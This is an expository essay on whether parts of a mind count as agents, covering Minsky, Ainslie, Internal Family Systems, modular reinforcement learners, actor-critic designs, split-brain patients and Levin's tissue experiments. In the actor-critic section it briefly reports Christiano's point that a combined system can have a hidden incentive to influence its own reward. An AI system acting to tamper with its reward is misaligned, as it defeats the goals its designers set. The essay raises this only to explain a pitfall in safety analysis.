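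Byrnes could reply that hardwired circuits trained those preferences and can override them at any moment. The training is not a strong objection, since genes and parents shape everyone's values, and those values are still their own. The power to override matters more, because nausea can end a thought that the learned guess favored. But an agent can be interrupted and still be an agent, as people are when they fall asleep while reading.

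Suppose a surgeon replaced the hardwired part of this loop with a wire that always returned the learned guess unchanged as the valence, and the rest of the body kept working. The person could still think of the sweater and climb the stairs. If someone told them the sweater was in the car, they could turn round and go outside. They would have explicit goals and adapt to news about how to achieve them. But their predictors would now have only their own later guesses to learn from, so their likes and dislikes would gradually stop matching what the body needs.

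The need for endorsement therefore shows that the Learning Subsystem isn't independent, but not that it isn't an agent. Byrnes may only mean that it isn't independent, since the error he describes is treating either subsystem by itself as "a kind of independent agent". The hunger striker's cortex and striatum can together represent her freedom, rank it above a meal and work out how to last another day. They would qualify as an agent under the two premises that exclude the hypothalamus, even if they could never have come to care about freedom without it.

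## When a part of a mind does count as an agent

The cortex and striatum together may be an agent even though they depend on the hypothalamus. Some well-known theories go much further and treat a person as many agents. Plato used cases of inner conflict, such as a thirsty man who refuses to drink, to argue that the soul has parts. He thought a single thing could not be both drawn to the water and held back from it. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* replies that this depends on what a self is. It distinguishes a "persona", which emerges from mental processes, from a "substrate", which underlies them. Several conflicting personas might share one substrate, in which case a person would be many selves in one sense and one self in another.

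A subagent is a part of a mind that is said to be an agent itself. To judge whether a part deserves the name, we can ask three questions:

- Does it have its own world model?
- Does it have its own explicit goals?
- Can it control action without the rest?

The third question is whether the part can turn its goals into behavior without some other part making the choice. It can't require complete independence, because no part of a brain can do anything without a blood supply. A spinal reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove passes this test but fails the other two. The word "own" also matters, because if ten supposed subagents all use the same map of the world, it may be simpler to say that one agent has ten preferences.

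### Minsky's mindless agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the idea of a mind full of agents famous in *The Society of Mind* (1986), but he used the word "agent" for processes so simple that they need no mind. In his main example, a child stacking blocks, a process called Builder turns on three others, which start the tower, add blocks to it and determine when to stop. The one that adds blocks turns on Find, Get and Put. Find locates a block and contains nothing about towers.

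Minsky thought that Builder seems to know how to build a tower when considered with everything it controls, but that by itself it is only a switch that turns other processes on and off.

He explained inner conflict in the same way. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and both belong to Play, which competes with Eat. The longer Builder and Wrecker obstruct each other, the weaker Play becomes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Play starts with a strength of 5 and loses 1 for every second of conflict, while Eat has a constant strength of 3. After a little more than two seconds, Play is weaker than Eat, and the child leaves the blocks to look for a snack. Eat does nothing to exploit the conflict, since its strength stays the same throughout.

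Minsky's agents therefore fail all three tests, as he intended. They resemble the less and less clever homunculi that stop the regress of inner agents. Byrnes could accept that the hypothalamus is full of agents in this sense, since a hardwired switch would be one. *The Self* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of a later book, also discusses "multiple sub-personalities" and the need for several models of ourselves, but a single agent can have several models of itself.

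### Ainslie's bargaining interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time. His theory starts from the finding that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. The usual formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 13. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans to wait. On day 10 the smaller is worth 50 and the larger only 25, so she takes the smaller one. Her preference changes two days before the smaller reward is due. If she discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay, it would never change.

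Ainslie calls the competing motives interests. An interest in staying sober and an interest in drinking are each stronger at some times than at others, and each may act to limit the other. A man may pour his whisky down the sink in the morning because he expects to want it at night. Pigeons sometimes do something similar. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, most pigeons nearly always pecked a key for a small amount of food at once, although they would have received more by waiting. When they could peck another key earlier to stop the tempting one from becoming available, three out of ten did so consistently.

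People can also commit themselves without getting rid of a bottle or a key. In Ainslie's account, a drinker treats tonight's choice as a sign of what he will do on later nights. Suppose that every evening he chooses between a drink worth 50 now and a reward for abstaining worth 100 three days later. If he considers only tonight, the later reward is discounted to 25, so he drinks. But if he believes he will make the same choice on all fifteen evenings as he does tonight, the discounted totals are about 165.9 for drinking and 166.2 for abstaining, so he narrowly prefers to abstain. One exception could destroy his confidence in the whole series, which is why people prefer clear rules such as "never before a meal" or "never at all".

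Ainslie compares this to bargaining among people who must deal with each other repeatedly. The self deciding whether to drink tonight cooperates because betraying the later selves would lead them to betray it too. The Atlantic's *First Person Plural* (2008) says many researchers hold, to some degree, a similar view that each of us is a community of competing selves, in which one self's happiness often makes another miserable.

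These selves have explicit goals, at least while they are in charge. The man at the sink represents the coming evening and acts on that representation. But the selves don't have world models of their own. He knows how whisky affects him because he is the whole man, and tonight's drinker will have the same brain, memories and hands. The selves can't literally negotiate either, because the later one doesn't exist yet and can't make an offer. The present self can only predict what the later one will do. Ainslie gives a good reason to think that one person's goals can conflict over time and that people plan around the conflict, but he doesn't show that the brain contains one part that wants whisky and another that wants sobriety. His formula would work just as well without such parts.

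### Parts that protect a person

Therapists who use Internal Family Systems, a method Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, ask clients to talk to their parts. Parts called exiles carry painful memories. Managers try to prevent anything that would bring those memories back. Firefighters respond when prevention fails, for example by making the person drink or binge on food.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, tried to show how a brain could come to contain something like this. He imagines engineers designing a robot to avoid disasters. After a disaster, the robot stores a record of what led up to it. If a later situation resembles that record, a protective routine steers the robot away early. If the danger gets too close, an emergency routine takes over and acts regardless of the other consequences. The record corresponds to an exile, the protective routine to a manager and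 the emergency routine to a firefighter, and none of them has to be a little person.

Sotala's post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and "no straightforward hierarchy". He acknowledges that this makes it hard to explain how people behave coherently, because many ways of combining several agents' preferences produce inconsistent results. For instance, if three subagents rank work, rest and exercise differently, a majority may prefer work to rest, rest to exercise, and exercise to work.

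A case from the therapy literature shows what Sotala means by a subagent. A man called Richard doubts himself whenever he might speak confidently. In Sotala's account, a subsystem has learned to predict that people will dislike Richard if he seems confident, and it produces self-critical thoughts to keep him quiet.

Critics of this approach say that a learned rule would be enough to explain Richard's self-doubt. He once avoided something painful by keeping quiet, so situations that call for confidence now trigger self-doubt. The rule links a situation to a response and has no goals. Critics also object that the approach requires too many parts. If a person has five protective strategies and twenty sore subjects, a separate part for every combination would mean up to a hundred parts, while five strategies and twenty learned triggers would mean only twenty-five components.

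Sotala has replied that reinforcement alone can't explain everything. For example, a distressed baby cries without first learning that crying works. He has also noticed that an urge to keep playing a game can persist until the next morning, when there is no pain left to relieve. These are good reasons for an explanation to include innate reactions and persistent states, but neither observation requires a part with a goal. The hardwired circuits in Byrnes's model supply innate reactions, and the game may have become rewarding for its own sake.

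We would have stronger evidence that a protective part is an agent if it found a new method when the old one stopped working. Suppose a therapist trained Richard out of his critical thoughts, and he then lost his notes at the next meeting and arrived late to the one after. We would expect this if the part had a goal of keeping him quiet, but not if it only followed a rule that triggers self-doubt. But the goal might be Richard's own, since he may want to stay quiet without admitting it, and he can use everything he knows about meetings to do so.

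The method can be useful whichever account is right. A man who can't make himself work may think of his reluctance as stupid laziness. If someone suggests that he treat it as an intelligent agent and ask what it is after, he may realise that he hates his job. He can learn this about his own preferences even if his reluctance is not an agent.

### One learner for each need

Engineers can build subagents and test whether they help. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner with one made of four modules. Both had to keep four internal quantities, comparable to blood sugar and water balance, at a set point of 5. Each quantity started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each learner moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see only the nine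 squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn.

The single learner was a DQN, the kind of program that learned Atari games from the score. Its reward at each step was the fall in a combined measure of need:

D = √( Σ (5 − h)^4 )

where h is the level of each quantity and the sum runs over all four. The other learner had a separate DQN for each quantity, rewarded only for improving that one. For a single quantity, D is just (5 − h)². All the modules saw the same surroundings and all four levels, and the two designs had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

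The difference in rewards affects how much each system has to learn. Suppose the learner is 3 below its set point for food, 1 below for water and at its set point for everything else, and it can drink enough to raise its water level by 0.5. The water module gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The single learner gets about 0.05, because hunger makes up most of its combined measure. It therefore has to learn what water is worth at every level of hunger, whereas the water module's reward depends only on thirst.

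To choose a move, the program added up the modules' estimates for each direction. Here is an invented example with two modules:

| Move | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, toward the food | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Up, between the two | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Right, toward the water | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner goes up, although neither module gave that move its highest estimate.

The modular learner did well in two experiments. Learners of this type usually need to start with random moves to find out what is available. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the share of random moves took to fall from 100 percent to 1 percent, using periods of between one and 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with a longer period, but the modular learner hardly needed one. With almost no random moves, it performed as well as the best single learners or better. Their explanation is that when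 one module determines the move, the learner reaches places the other modules would not have chosen, so all the modules learn about more of the grid.

Halfway through training in the other experiment, the experimenters fixed one quantity at 20, far above anything the learners had seen. The modular learner kept the other three near their set points, but the single learner did not clearly recover. The formula for its reward may be part of the reason. With one quantity stuck 15 away from its set point, D is at least 225, and the reward for the drink is about 0.002, compared with 0.75 when there are no other needs. The test therefore shows a weakness in that way of combining needs, which a single learner that combines them differently might not have.

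The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in a variety of environments, and the modular design also handled a growing number of needs better. It suggests these advantages may explain why people "have long been described as consisting of 'multiple selves.'"

Whether the modules are selves is a separate question. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, calls them independent sub-agents that compete when the learner selects an action. *Reward Bases* describes similar designs as separate predictions for different kinds of reward. Its model learns these predictions and combines them according to what the animal currently needs, much as the rats in the salt experiment seem to have done. Predicting saltiness and sweetness separately does not make either prediction an agent.

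The second description fits better. A module stores estimates of reward and has no separate model of where each move leads. In those estimates, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The module also does not control action, because the program adds its estimates to those of the other modules.

A module that wanted food would also have an incentive to exaggerate. If it reported 50 for going left when the true value was 5, the learner would go left every time. But training corrects each estimate toward the reward that follows, so the exaggeration would disappear. If all the food vanished from the grid, the food module would learn to report zeros and, unlike a politician whose supporters were starving, would lose its influence without resisting.

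### The actor and the critic

The incentive to exaggerate raises a more general question about what a learning component is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues apply their causal adaptation test to a common design in reinforcement learning that has two components. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. Their method finds two decision-makers. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of whatever it chooses, and the critic's utility is

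W = −(R − Y)²

where R is the reward that arrives and Y is the rating the critic gave. If the critic rates a button at 5 and pressing it brings 7, W is −4. The critic does best when its rating is exactly right.

Suppose the left button gives a reward of 3 and the right button gives a reward of 7. The critic learns these values, and the actor presses the right button. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic reverses its ratings with further training, and the actor moves to the left button. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's ratings fixed, the actor keeps pressing the right button. The critic therefore responds directly to changes in the rewards, which affect the actor only through the critic's ratings.

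The two components together pursue reward, although neither has reward as its own goal. The critic, for example, would meet its goal equally well if a button gave no reward, as long as the critic had predicted none. In a less detailed model that leaves out the ratings and keeps only the action, its result and the reward, the method finds one agent, whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

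Choosing the wrong level of detail for a model can hide a safety problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out an apparently reasonable model of this design in which the critic is the only agent. Under standard methods of analysis, that model implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward, but the system's play shows that it does try to. A designer who looked for the dangerous goal in one component at a time would miss it, because the goal belongs to the combined system.

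The example also shows that a very simple system can count as a decision-maker by this test. The actor could be just a rule that picks the largest number on a list. The critic predicts reward but need not represent what the actions lead to. Neither has an explicit goal or can do anything useful without the other.

The reward R, by contrast, is not a decision-maker at either level of detail. In this design, it is a fixed function of what happens, so it doesn't change when its effects change. If treasure earns a point, it still earns a point after it becomes worthless to the engineers, or even harmful. For the same reason, the hardwired circuits that make sugar pleasant are probably not decision-makers either, at least within one lifetime.

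Some reward functions can change. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender whose reward comes from a model of how users will react. If engineers build that model from records of past clicks, the reward will change when people respond differently. They still treat this reward as the recommender's goal and not as a second agent. Their definition requires a decision-maker to adapt for the sake of an effect, so the adaptation should stop once the effect is no longer possible.

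This extra condition helps classify the circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that raises aggression after each won fight. If experimenters disconnected the circuit from the mouse's behavior but arranged for the mouse to keep winning, a system that adjusted aggression in order to win would have no reason to go on adjusting it. A simple tally of wins would keep rising. Nobody seems to have tried this, but a tally seems more likely. If it did keep rising, the circuit would learn from experience without being a decision-maker.

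### Two halves of a divided brain

The strongest human evidence for agents within a mind comes from people whose corpus callosum was cut to treat severe epilepsy. This bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres (Fernandez 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*) is the main connection between the two halves of the cortex.

Patients seem remarkably normal after the operation, which made researchers wonder what the corpus callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Roger Sperry investigated this in cats and monkeys. He cut the corpus callosum and the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to its own side of the brain. He then trained an animal with one eye covered and moved the cover to the other eye. The animal generally behaved as if it had never seen the task.

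Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing human patients in the 1960s. Each half of the brain receives what a person sees on the opposite side and has finer control over the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. When the experimenters showed a picture on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. A patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why.

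In another test with Joe, the experimenters flashed a digit on his left. He guessed aloud what it was, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like two agents playing a game, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain*, a review whose twelve authors disagree about how to interpret the evidence. But it could also be one person who knew the answer and found it hard to say.

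Results from another patient, known as P.S., concern goals more directly. Unusually, the right half of his brain understood a good deal of language. When Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked him what job he wanted, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. When they put the question to the right half alone, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with letter tiles. Taken at face value, this means the two halves had different career goals. But it is one answer from one patient, and people who haven't had brain surgery can also give different answers when asked twice.

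The evidence for two agents has weakened since then. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that split-brain patients could indicate, with either hand or in words, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and naming pictures on the right, regardless of how he responded. The classic account predicts instead that the left hand would do best with things on the left, and speech with things on the right.

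Perception therefore seems to be mostly divided, while the control of action is at least partly unified. Most patients can't tell whether a shape on one side is the same as a shape on the other. De Haan and colleagues describe three ways in which the halves might still coordinate:

- Connections deep in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, may carry some information across. The superior colliculus, for example, receives visual information from both halves and sends it to both.
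- Each half may have some control over the arm on its own side.
- One half may give the other hints, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. Patients have often had many years to learn this.

Two agents could use any of these to act as one, so the results from 2017 don't settle the matter. Later experiments with one patient, DDC, have the same problem. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very poor at matching two things on opposite sides, although he felt confident about his answers. He could combine information from the two sides if the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. The paper concludes that conscious processes remain unified, but a slow task also gives two separate halves more time to exchange hints.

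Daily life provides evidence for both views. Some patients have a hand that reaches for clothes they don't want to wear. Yet *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that they describe this as an annoying malfunction and do not report another personality taking over. That description comes from the half of the brain that controls speech, so it may not reflect what happens in the other half.

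De Haan and colleagues propose a better test. Experimenters could ask a patient to choose one of four options and indicate the choice only by imagining something, such as playing tennis. Brain scans might then reveal what each half had chosen, before either could give the other a hint. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time. The chance that they would agree ten times in a row is

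(1/4)^10 ≈ 1 in a million

Frequent disagreement between the two halves would be strong evidence for two decision-makers, but perfect agreement would be harder to interpret, because halves with the same memories and tastes might often prefer the same thing.

Kenton and colleagues' method has a similar difficulty. When a human and a robot have exactly the same utility, the method wrongly counts them as a single agent. The two halves of a divided brain share a body, a hypothalamus and a brainstem. If both want lunch, the method might count them as one agent even if neither half knew what the other was thinking.

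Half a cortex, with a brainstem and a body, can evidently support an agent. Surgeons have removed or disconnected an entire half of the cortex in some patients, mostly children, and many of them grow up to hold conversations, make plans and go to work. After a complete split, the right half may therefore have its own world model and goals, and at least some control of the left hand. The imagery test would show whether it makes its own choices.

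Recent studies have found that a small part of the corpus callosum can be enough to keep the two halves of the brain working together. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues compared three patients who had a complete cut with one who kept only the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. The three showed the usual signs of division, but the fourth performed as if his whole corpus callosum were intact, even on tasks that should have depended on the missing part. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity was coordinated normally across the brain with only one centimetre of the splenium left. So whether a brain contains one agent or two may depend on a thin strip of fibres, although each half is equally capable with or without it.

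### Cells and tissues with small goals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks agents exist at every scale of the body. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he ranks them by the size of the goals they can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium's goals extend over a tiny region and a short period, while a person can try to influence what happens on another continent after her death. Tissues fall in between, with goals that concern the shape of an organ or a whole body. Levin describes cancer as cells losing contact with this larger goal and going back to pursuing their own.

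Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. If experimenters cut one up and briefly interfere with the electrical signals between its cells, some pieces grow a head at each end. If they later cut a two-headed worm in plain water, its pieces grow two heads again, although nobody has changed its genes. He concludes that the tissue stores a target shape, which experimenters can rewrite. In another experiment, tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they belonged.

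Feedback can explain both results. A thermostat has a target that anyone can change by turning the dial, and a torpedo reaches its ship from unusual starting points. The explanation for the worms may be even simpler. Their cells' electrical state might have two stable patterns and stay in whichever one it is pushed into, without comparing anything with a target, just as a marble in a bowl with two hollows stays in the second hollow after someone pushes it there.

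In 1890, the psychologist William James described what would count as better evidence. Iron filings move toward a magnet, and if someone puts a card in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he finds a way round or over it. The equivalent for a tissue would be an obstacle it could get past only by first becoming less like its target. A process that always reduces the present error would get stuck, while one that could forecast the result of a detour might take it.

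The tissue would have to do this on its first attempt, and the obstacle would have to be new to the species, because normal development includes many detours that natural selection has built in, such as the tail a tadpole grows and then loses.

Levin describes a case that comes closer to this. The heads of planarian flatworms fall apart in water containing barium, and the worms then grow new heads that can tolerate it. The worms have presumably rarely encountered barium, yet their cells change the activity of a fairly small number of genes. If the cells could pick out those genes without trying others first, simple feedback would be a poor explanation. But barium overexcites cells, and a general response to overexcitation might also work against barium. Experimenters could test this by exposing the worms to several unfamiliar poisons that do different kinds of damage.

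Levin also defends his view on practical grounds. He thinks we should attribute as much agency to a system as helps us predict and control it, which resembles Dennett's intentional stance. He believes that thinking about stored goals has led his laboratory to experiments that others would not have tried. By this practical standard, a tissue could count as an agent without forecasting anything, and Levin's claim would be compatible with the feedback description.

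### The verdicts

The table applies the three questions to each candidate. Where the evidence is incomplete, it gives the answer that currently seems most likely.

| Candidate | Own world model? | Own explicit goals? | Controls action without the rest? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's agents | No | No | No | Simple processes |
| Ainslie's interests | No, the whole person's | Yes, while in charge | No, they use the whole person | One person at different times |
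| Sotala's parts | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Useful description; learned rules may be enough |
| Dulberg's modules | No | No | No, the program adds their estimates | Separate value estimates |
| Actor and critic | No | No | No | Two decision-makers by the causal test, but one agent in the fuller sense at most |
| Fixed reward function | No | No | No | Not an agent |
| Steering Subsystem | Very narrow at most | None found | Yes, for some innate reactions | Not an agent that plans |
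| Learning Subsystem | Yes | Yes | Partly; hardwired circuits can override it | Probably an agent, but a dependent one |
| Right half of the cortex after a complete split | Yes | Probably | Partly | Strongest case for a second agent; unsettled |
| Tissues | Not shown | A target shape at most | Yes, for growth and repair | Feedback is enough so far |

In an intact brain, the right half of the cortex presumably has as much knowledge and as many goals as it does after the operation. Few people would call it a second agent, though, because whatever one half learns or wants is soon available to the other, and the two halves settle on a single course of action. So a part can have all the abilities of an agent and still not be a separate one. The hypothalamus and brainstem also have many connections to the cortex, but cutting those connections would not turn the hardwired part into a planner.
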